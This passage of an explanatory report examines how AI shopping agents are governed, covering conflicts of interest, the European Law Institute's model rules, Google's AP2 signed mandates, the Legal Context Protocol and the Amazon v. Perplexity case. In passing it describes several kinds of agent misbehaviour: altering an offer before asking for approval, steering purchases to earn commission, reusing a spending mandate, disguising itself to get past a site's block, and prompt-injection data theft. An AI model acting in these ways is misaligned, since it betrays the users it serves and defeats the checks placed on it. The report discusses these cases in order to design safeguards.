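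Ordinary software could prevent some of this by copying the latest offer directly from the other side's message into the request for approval, so that the agent could not change $48 to $52. The user would still depend on the agent for advice, such as whether the seller is likely to go lower.

### Agents with divided interests

The agent's supplier may also have reasons to put its own interests first. In *AI Loyalty* (2020), Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues argued that designers should treat loyalty as a goal of its own, alongside fairness and privacy. They called an AI system loyal to the degree that it minimises conflicts of interest, makes the rest transparent, and puts its users' interests first. They expected loyal products to appeal to customers, and discussed ways to encourage loyalty, from market competition to strict regulation.

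Much of the industry may earn its money from the other side, which can set a supplier's interests against the user's. Suppose a free shopping agent can buy the same kettle from one shop for $40 or from another for $46, and the second shop pays the agent's supplier a 10% commission. If the agent chooses the second shop, the user pays $6 more and the supplier earns $4.60. The user could read a notice that the supplier "may earn a commission" and still not know that the kettle was available for $40.

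Even a fee from the user can cause a conflict of interest. If the supplier takes 5% of each sale, it earns $3.25 when a bicycle sells for $65 and $3.75 when it sells for $75. Holding out for the higher price could bring the owner $9.50 more but the supplier only 50 cents more, and both get nothing if the buyer leaves. The supplier would therefore prefer its agent to settle quickly.

Competition alone seems too weak to solve this. Participants in Project Deal hardly noticed that a weaker model had got them worse prices, and a deliberately disloyal agent would be just as hard to detect. A company that supplies both sides' agents has a further conflict of interest. Human agents generally need informed consent from both clients to act for both, but a user may not know which company's model the other side is using.

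Some professions deal with such conflicts through specific duties and tests. Colliander reports that Project Swap's researchers point to American stockbrokers, who must seek the best available price for their clients, and to the licensing exams that brokers and advisers must pass. The researchers suggest that AI agents may need similar certification, including a test of whether the agent has understood its client. A loyal agent that misunderstood its client could still buy the wrong thing.

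### Europe's model rules for digital assistants

The most detailed proposal for consumers comes from the European Law Institute (ELI), a non-profit organisation that drafts proposals for European law. Its members adopted the proposal's 25 articles in April 2025 (ELI, *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants*, 2025). The articles have no legal force unless a legislature enacts them.

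The rules separate the contract under which a company supplies the assistant to a consumer from the contract under which the consumer uses it to buy something from a business. The home coffee drinker whose agent orders 1,000 bags instead of 10 may therefore have a claim against the assistant's supplier as well as a dispute with the roaster.

The first principle in the European Law Institute's interim report, *EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision-Making (ADM)*, is that an assistant's actions count as the consumer's. A consumer can't escape an ordinary order for 10 bags, for example, merely because software placed it.

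According to the European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025), article 6 requires suppliers to keep the consumer in control. The assistant can wait for her to confirm a purchase or give her a chance to object. If it does neither, the supplier must let her opt out entirely. An objection period protects her only if it is long enough and the notice is accurate.

Twigg-Flesner (2023), in *Algorithmic Contracts and Consumer Law*, presented earlier draft principles that included disclosing an assistant's preset criteria and protecting the assistant from manipulation by sellers. Preset criteria can matter as much as bargaining, because an assistant that considers only shops with next-day delivery may miss the cheapest coffee.

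Articles 12 and 15 deal with possible conflicts of interest between suppliers and consumers. They also require a supplier to warn users about trading partners it knows to be problematic. A supplier that kept sending orders to a shop it knew didn't deliver would break this duty, even if it took no commission.

**Unexpected acts.** Article 22 limits the attribution of an assistant's acts to the consumer when she could not reasonably have expected them. The order for 1,000 bags would probably qualify. Under UNCITRAL's similar rule, it also matters whether the other side knew, or should have known, that the order was unexpected. ELI's summary of article 22 mentions only the consumer's expectations. A test based on those alone would protect her better, but it could leave a roaster who had no reason to doubt the order with 990 unwanted bags.

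Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, raised this concern about fairness to traders at ELI's webinar. She also questioned whether the rules really treat assistants as tools, since they contain many features of agency law. The rules include a chapter on suppliers' liability to third parties, which could let the roaster claim from the supplier. Speakers at the webinar also discussed the role of insurance and the idea that suppliers are best placed to avoid such risks.

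Tang thought some of the liability rules might burden suppliers enough to discourage innovation. Dirk Staudenmayer, a European Commission official, praised the project but warned that some provisions were too rigid. Their worry is reasonable for a small developer that can't predict every mistake. But if the supplier escapes liability, the consumer or the roaster has to pay for a fault in software that neither can repair.

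The European Law Institute (ELI) and UNCITRAL are jointly drafting contract terms that will cover consumers as well as businesses. The project runs until March 2027, according to *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*.

### What consumer regulators can do

Consumer law already applies to companies that use agents, but Busch (2025), in *Consumer Law for AI Agents*, argues that EU law assumes people make their own buying decisions. Rules about clear buttons and prominent warnings, for example, do little for someone whose agent buys without showing her the page.

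The European Commission planned to propose a Digital Fairness Act in the last quarter of 2026. It had called for action on manipulative web design, addictive features, influencer marketing and profiling that exploits consumers' weaknesses. *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (Busch, Fletcher and Ledger, 2026) recommends giving consumers a simple button to refuse personalised advertising and offers, and banning personalised advertising that exploits temporary vulnerabilities, such as a person's emotional state. Apple, Temu and TikTok were among the companies that supported the project, though the researchers alone are responsible for its conclusions.

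These proposals mainly concern people using websites and apps, but the second could matter for negotiating agents too. If a seller's agent detects that a buyer is desperate, it can raise the price for her alone. A ban limited to advertising might not apply to a price offered in a private negotiation, so lawmakers would have to decide whether to cover bargaining too.

Busch and colleagues also want every company involved in a purchase to share responsibility for compliance, including app stores and payment services. This would suit agents well, because a payment service can block an order for 1,000 bags even if the assistant's checks fail.

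Since April 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has been able to decide itself whether a company has broken consumer law, and to fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. A shop would risk such a fine if its agent invented rival buyers to hurry customers, because the ban on misleading practices has no exception for software.

A shop may refuse to deal with a consumer's own agent. The law firm Freshfields lists suggestions for EU law that include a right to use a digital assistant and limits on contract terms that block its users without justification. Assistants would also have to disclose how they select products. A shop can have good reasons to block an unknown program, such as fraud or a history of disputed orders. Whether a refusal is justified may depend on whether the agent can prove whom it represents and what that person has allowed it to buy.

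## Proving what an agent may do

Suppose a coffee roaster gets a message from a software agent asking to buy 10 bags of beans for a café at $15 each. The roaster has to decide whether the café really sent the agent and whether the agent may spend $150. A reputation score would help only a little, because it describes how the agent has behaved in the past, not what the café has authorised today.

Online shops normally rely on a person to type a password or confirm a code from the bank. When an agent shops alone, digital signatures can replace part of that check. A digital signature is a number that software computes from a document and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed that exact text. The check fails if even one character has changed.

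### One purchase through Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 with more than 60 partners, including Mastercard and PayPal, according to Eco's *AP2 Protocol Explained*. The protocol relies on mandates, which are signed, machine-readable records of what a principal has authorised an agent to do.

The first version of AP2 focused on purchases that the user approves on the spot. It called the approved basket a "cart mandate" and the user's advance permission an "intent mandate". AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, available by June 2026, renamed these documents and set out how an agent can buy while the user is away. An open mandate sets limits, and a closed mandate covers one exact purchase. Each can be a checkout mandate, which covers what the agent may buy, or a payment mandate, which covers what it may pay.

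If the café owner wants her agent to reorder beans while she is on holiday, the purchase could go like this:

1. The agent drafts two open mandates, which allow up to 12 bags of espresso beans and up to $180 and expire after a week. The owner reads and signs them on a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code instead of a language model. The mandates include the agent's public key, so a thief who copied them could not use them without the agent's secret key.
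2. The agent puts together an order for 10 bags. The roaster signs this checkout, which fixes the items and the price of $150.
3. The agent signs a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate with its own key. Both contain a hash of the roaster's checkout, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the order.
4. The agent sends the payment mandates to the owner's digital wallet. The wallet checks that $150 is within the limit and releases a payment credential for this order.
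5. The agent passes the credential and the checkout mandates to the roaster, whose software checks that the fingerprint matches and that 10 bags are within the limit of 12.
6. The roaster's payment processor checks that the credential belongs to this order and charges the card. The agent receives one receipt for the order and another for the payment.

If the owner were present, she would sign the closed mandates herself and would not need the open ones.

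These checks would have stopped the order for 1,000 bags that left the café owner owing $15,000. The roaster's software and the wallet would each have detected that the order exceeded the limit, and either could have refused it. Version 0.2 requires ordinary code to perform every check, so no one can get an exception by sending a persuasive message.

The rule against reusing a mandate looks weaker. An agent that has presented an open mandate may not present it again unless it gets a rejection. Otherwise it could buy 10 bags from each of several roasters on one permission. But this rule relies on the agent to comply, and the specification treats the agent as a potential attacker. The wallet could better enforce the rule by refusing a second payment under the same mandate.

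The card network sees less than the roaster. In the 2025 version, the payment mandate always shows the network and the card's issuer that an agent took part and whether the user was present. They can require more details of the basket only with the user's consent. In version 0.2, the payment mandate contains the checkout's fingerprint. Someone could still identify an order from its fingerprint by collecting the roaster's checkouts for common orders and looking for a match. The roaster therefore has to use a type of signature with a random element, so that identical orders produce different fingerprints.

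If the owner later denies that she authorised the purchase, the roaster can produce the checkout mandate and its receipt, and the wallet or the payment processor can produce the payment mandate and its receipt. The adjudicator recomputes the fingerprint to confirm that all four documents concern the same order. The specification does not cover how long the companies must keep these documents or how an adjudicator obtains them. It also does not specify who bears the loss, because each payment network writes its own rules on liability.

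### What a signature cannot show

A signature shows that someone approved a text, not that the agent understood what the person wanted. In one of AP2's own examples, an agent picks blue shoes instead of red ones, and the user then approves the basket. The signed mandate lists blue shoes, so it would help the shop in a dispute. If the agent had bought the blue shoes on its own, against a signed instruction to buy red ones, comparing the instruction with the purchase record would reveal the mistake.

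A misunderstanding at the first step is harder to catch, because the agent drafts the mandates that limit it. Suppose the café owner asks for "the usual", meaning decaffeinated beans, and the agent writes "espresso beans". If she signs without noticing, every later check will succeed even though the wrong coffee arrives.

The 2025 version is meant to prevent this by having the agent restate, in ordinary language, how it has interpreted the user's request. A seller who finds the instructions too vague can also require the user to come back and choose. For instance, if an agent has $1,000 to buy two concert tickets near the stage, and three sets of seats qualify, the seller can insist that the user pick one. Both safeguards depend on the user reading carefully, which people tend to stop doing when the requests are frequent.

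The checks also say nothing about whether the price is good, so an agent could pay $180 for $150 worth of beans.

An early mandate could even raise the price the user pays. In the 2025 design, the seller's agent can receive the intent mandate before it makes an offer. In AP2's example, a user wants a jacket in a green that is unavailable and will pay up to 20% more for it. The seller finds one and offers it at a higher price. If the jacket normally costs $100, the seller knows the user would pay $120 and has little reason to ask for $110. Liu's negotiation tests showed how much such a disclosure can cost the user.

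Version 0.2 reduces this risk. The agent must reveal only the limits that each party needs to check, so the owner's $180 cap can go in the payment mandate, which her wallet checks and the roaster doesn't need to see. But neither version covers negotiation. The 2025 roadmap lists real-time negotiation between buyers' and sellers' agents as a long-term goal, so for now the protocol mostly secures the last step of a deal.

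### Which terms the agents agreed to

A mandate can settle how many bags the agent may buy, but the café's right to return stale beans depends on the roaster's terms. In June 2026, the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit that resolves disputes outside court, launched the Legal Context Protocol with the technology company Integra Ledger. The AAA's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* lists Google, IBM, Circle and Wayfair among the founding contributors.

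A seller publishes a small file called legal-context.json at a standard place on its website, so agents know where to look. Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard* requires only one entry in the file, the address of a document containing the terms. The document can be in any format, but it must be a separate file that an agent can download and keep, not part of a web page. The seller can add other entries, such as the document's fingerprint, a returns policy and a clause on how to resolve disputes.

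The café's agent downloads the terms, computes their fingerprint and compares it with the one the roaster quoted for the sale. If the fingerprints match and the terms are acceptable, the agent pays. The payment record includes the fingerprint, and both sides keep a copy of the terms.

Suppose those terms gave the café 14 days to return the beans, and the roaster later produces a copy that gives 7. Anyone can compute the fingerprints of both copies, and only the original's will match the one recorded with the payment. But the fingerprint is optional. If the roaster publishes only the required address, agents can find the terms but can't prove what they were on the day of the sale.

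A March 2026 draft of the Legal Context Protocol set out three levels of acceptance for agents. For tiny purchases, such as a tenth of a cent for a piece of data, paying counted as accepting the terms. For subscriptions and licences, the buyer also signed the fingerprint. For supply contracts, the agents could negotiate the terms before both sides signed the result.

The parties choose which law governs the sale and how they will handle disputes, for example by arbitration, and record these choices with the other terms. The protocol has no court or arbitrator of its own. A clause can have its own fingerprint, which lets an agent confirm that the clause matches a published standard one without interpreting every word.

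The American Arbitration Association says the protocol makes an agreement provable but not enforceable. A judge or arbitrator could still find that a term was unfair or that the agent had no authority to accept it. In *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?*, the association adds that the protocol does not solve hallucinations, model mistakes or problems with an agent's authority.

A perfect record of the terms may mostly benefit whoever wrote them. If the café's agent accepts 40 pages of terms without noticing that disputes must go to arbitration abroad, the fingerprint will prove that the clause was there. AP2 lets developers define new kinds of limits for mandates, so an owner could perhaps forbid purchases without a right of return. This would require sellers to publish terms in a form that ordinary code can check, but the standard lets them choose the format.

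### When the shop objects: Amazon v. Perplexity

Neither protocol requires a seller to deal with an agent. The leading court case on that question concerns Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity. Users can ask its built-in Assistant to find and buy things on Amazon through their own accounts. The Assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Only the browser on the user's computer communicates with Amazon.

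The two companies had clashed in 2024 over an earlier product that placed orders through Amazon accounts managed by Perplexity. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer, Kaba (2025), wrote that Perplexity had agreed to stop using agents in the store until the companies reached terms. In August 2025, Amazon found Comet shopping there and blocked it. According to the letter, Perplexity released within 24 hours a version that got around the block.

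Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. Amazon's conditions of use require agents to identify themselves, but Comet presented itself to the site as Google's Chrome browser. Amazon argued that it can't monitor agents or stop harmful ones if they look like human customers. In the letter, Kaba cited reports that attackers could use prompt injection to steal data through Comet, and complained that Comet might miss the best price or delivery option and didn't let customers add products to an existing delivery.

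In a public statement, Amazon compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a delivery app deals with a restaurant as a business of its own, whereas Comet acts inside the account of an existing Amazon customer.

Perplexity argued that directing the Assistant is no different from opening a browser and visiting the site (PYMNTS, *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*). On this view, the user is the one shopping and has permission to do so. Perplexity also argued that Amazon wanted to protect its own AI tools and keep showing customers advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*).

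Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* largely takes the user's side. Amazon earns money from sponsored products near the top of its search results, and an agent can skip them and rank products by what its user wants. Browsers have also long imitated one another because some websites disable features for browsers they don't recognise. Chrome's identification text, for example, includes the names "Mozilla" and "Safari". That is a good reason for a new browser to resemble Chrome, but a more obvious explanation for its agent having no label of its own is that Amazon would have blocked a labelled agent.

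In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of customers' Amazon accounts until the case was decided. She found that Amazon would probably win because Perplexity lacked Amazon's authorisation, whether or not the users had given theirs, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put the order on hold before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

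On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains the reasoning. The federal law punishes whoever "accesses" a computer without authorisation. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, so the judges asked whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers through the Assistant. They decided that the user had accessed them, with the Assistant's help. The Assistant could not have broken the law either, because it was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

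The judges were also wary because the same law carries criminal penalties. Under Amazon's reading, customers might have committed a crime by letting an agent shop for them. When a criminal law is ambiguous, American courts generally choose the reading that favours the accused.

Amazon asked the appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the decision had weakened website owners' control over powerful and possibly destructive agents, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The refusal left Comet free to shop on Amazon while the lawsuit went back to the lower court.

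A user's permission was enough to defeat Amazon's request for an immediate ban, but the court did not give users a general right to use agents on a shopping site that objects to them. The court noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) includes comments by the law professor Eric Goldman, who asks what the decision means for Perplexity's users. If they are the ones who access Amazon's computers, Amazon might make its claims against them instead. It could at least close their accounts for breaking its terms, which many customers would fear more than a lawsuit.

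The result also depended on how Perplexity built its product. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) warns that the result may differ for an agent if its supplier's servers connect directly to a website. That could matter a lot for negotiating agents, because one that haggles overnight while its user's laptop is closed has to run on a server, though its user may see no difference from Comet.

The judges also didn't decide whether an agent must identify itself. If agents must identify themselves and shops may refuse them for any reason, large platforms can exclude every agent that competes with their own. A shop could also let an agent in and show it higher prices. But if agents may hide, a shop can't tell which orders came from an agent that attackers have taken over. The fairest rule would probably require agents to identify themselves and allow shops to refuse them only for stated reasons,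 such as fraud or a known security flaw. The suggestions for EU law that Freshfields lists go in that direction. Someone would still have to judge whether a shop's stated reason was the real one.

### Rules agreed between companies

Companies that trade regularly can avoid some of these disputes by agreeing on rules before their agents meet. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) divides the use of agents into three tiers by how much governance the agents share. The researchers are at Australia's Gradient Institute, and the Australian government funded their work.

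Under singular governance, one organisation controls all the agents and can inspect or stop any of them. Under federated governance, several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment with agreed rules, and none can control the whole system alone. In an open environment, agents meet through public infrastructure and no central authority governs them. A company has fewer controls in each successive arrangement, and more of them depend on other organisations.

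Suppose a chain of 40 cafés uses a procurement agent to buy beans from the roaster's sales agent. If both agents belonged to the chain, an engineer could read both sides' records and correct either agent. Because they belong to different companies, the two sides need an agreement, which might look like this:

| Subject | What the chain and the roaster could agree |
|---|---|
| Obligations | The roaster's agent confirms each order within an hour, and both companies keep all messages for two years |
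| Configuration | Neither company changes its agent's model without a week's notice and a test run |
| Liability | A company pays for losses that its own agent's faults cause, and a person must confirm any order above 2,000 bags |
| Disputes | Trading stops, both sides hand over their records, and an arbitrator decides |

Suppose the chain's agent orders "50 cases", with 12 bags in each. The roaster has just replaced its model, and the new one treats a case as a single bag. The roaster ships 50 bags instead of 600, and some of the cafés run out of coffee. Each agent's own records look normal. The order came from an authorised agent, stayed within its limits and had a valid signature, so AP2's checks might not catch the problem if the checkout also listed "50 cases". The test run could have caught the mismatch. If it didn't, the shared records would show how each side read the order, and the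 liability clause would probably make the roaster pay.

Reid and colleagues warn that misaligned incentives cause new failures at this tier. If the fault had gone the other way, and the roaster's new model had charged for 600 bags and shipped 50, the roaster would have gained from it and had less reason to look for it. The chain might therefore want a right to audit the roaster's agent, but the roaster would want to keep its pricing instructions secret from a customer. An independent auditor could look at both sides' records, but someone would have to pay for one.

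The framework doesn't cover deliberate breaches of the agreed rules, so a roaster that secretly changed its model would fall under ordinary contract law. It also focuses on organisations' agents and doesn't directly cover two consumers' agents trading a used bicycle.

The tiers help explain the dispute over Comet. Amazon treats its store as a shared environment whose rules agents must follow, though Amazon alone writes them. Perplexity treats the store as part of the open Web, where a browser serves its user. The Ninth Circuit did not choose between these views in its decision.

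### How separate agent markets should be

While the Australian framework covers who can control a group of agents, *Virtual Agent Economies*, by Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, examines how easily trouble among agents can spread to everyone else. It calls a market of AI agents a "sandbox economy" and classifies such markets by their origin and permeability. People may design a market, or it may emerge without a plan. Money and its effects pass freely between a permeable market and the human economy, but stay inside an impermeable one.

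An impermeable market might let agents trade in credits that nobody can exchange for dollars. If a faulty program overpaid as wildly as Quoine's did, people could cancel the credits and start again. Quoine's trades were harder to undo because they involved real bitcoin, which B2C2 could sell elsewhere. But complete separation also removes most of the benefit, because agents could not buy real goods, such as coffee for a café.

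Tomašev and colleagues expect a large and highly permeable agent economy to emerge by default. Payment protocols are likely to speed this up, because they connect agents to ordinary bank cards. A mandate provides a small barrier, since an agent with a $180 limit can't lose $15,000. Limits on single purchases do less against a failure that affects many agents at once. If 100,000 agents on the same model misread the same listing and each spend $180, they spend $18 million without any of them exceeding its mandate. To stop that, a payment network would need to detect the sudden rise in spending and delay the payments, much as stock exchanges pause trading when prices fall too fast.

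The two approaches work best together. The café chain and the roaster know each other and can decide who pays for a misread order, but their agreement can't protect them from a panic among strangers' agents that drives up the price of beans. A barrier around the whole market might contain the panic, but it would not determine who owes the chain for 550 missing bags.

### Who pays, and who decides which agents count

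The basic version of the Legal Context Protocol is the easiest of these schemes to adopt. Its designers say any company can do it in five minutes, which seems right for a shop that already has its terms in a file. AP2 takes more work for sellers, who must sign checkouts, verify mandates and keep evidence, although they can pay a technology company to do this for them. A federated agreement needs lawyers and test runs, so it makes sense for a chain that buys thousands of bags but hardly for a single café.

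Disputes also cost money, and it makes no sense to pay an arbitrator several hundred dollars to recover $150 worth of coffee. For small purchases, signed records will mostly be useful in the refund procedures that card companies already run, where a seller can submit a mandate as evidence. AP2's designers deliberately kept their scheme close to those procedures.

Companies also have to decide whether the investment is worthwhile yet. The American Arbitration Association quotes a forecast by the research firm Gartner that AI agents will handle 90% of purchases between businesses by 2028. The forecast looks optimistic, since few of the procurement leaders in the Zycus survey already let agents negotiate purchases. Even so, a common standard is easier to agree on before every large retailer has built its own.

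All these specifications are open, but companies still decide which agents to admit. A signature is useful only if there is reason to trust the key behind it, and the 2025 version of AP2 left open who should issue trusted keys. Banks, payment networks, governments and merchants were all candidates. In the meantime, companies keep their own lists of approved agents, wallets and merchants. A small developer's agent could follow every rule and still be useless if the major wallets left it off their lists. Similarly, Amazon could adopt AP2 and still decline to approve Comet.

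AP2 also allows one company to fill several or all of the protocol's roles. A company that supplied the shopping agent, the wallet and the shop would then be checking its own agent's orders. Nobody independent would see the results, and a customer in a dispute with the company would have to rely on it for the evidence. Keeping the wallet separate from the seller would require little change, since most shoppers already pay with a card from a bank that doesn't own the shop.

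The Legal Context Protocol raises a milder form of the same concern. The AAA earns fees from arbitration, so it may benefit if the protocol leads more sellers to name it in their terms. The protocol does not require sellers to choose the AAA, and its founders say they designed it so that a neutral foundation can take it over. Until that happens, small sellers and consumers have less say in the protocol than the large companies that helped launch it.
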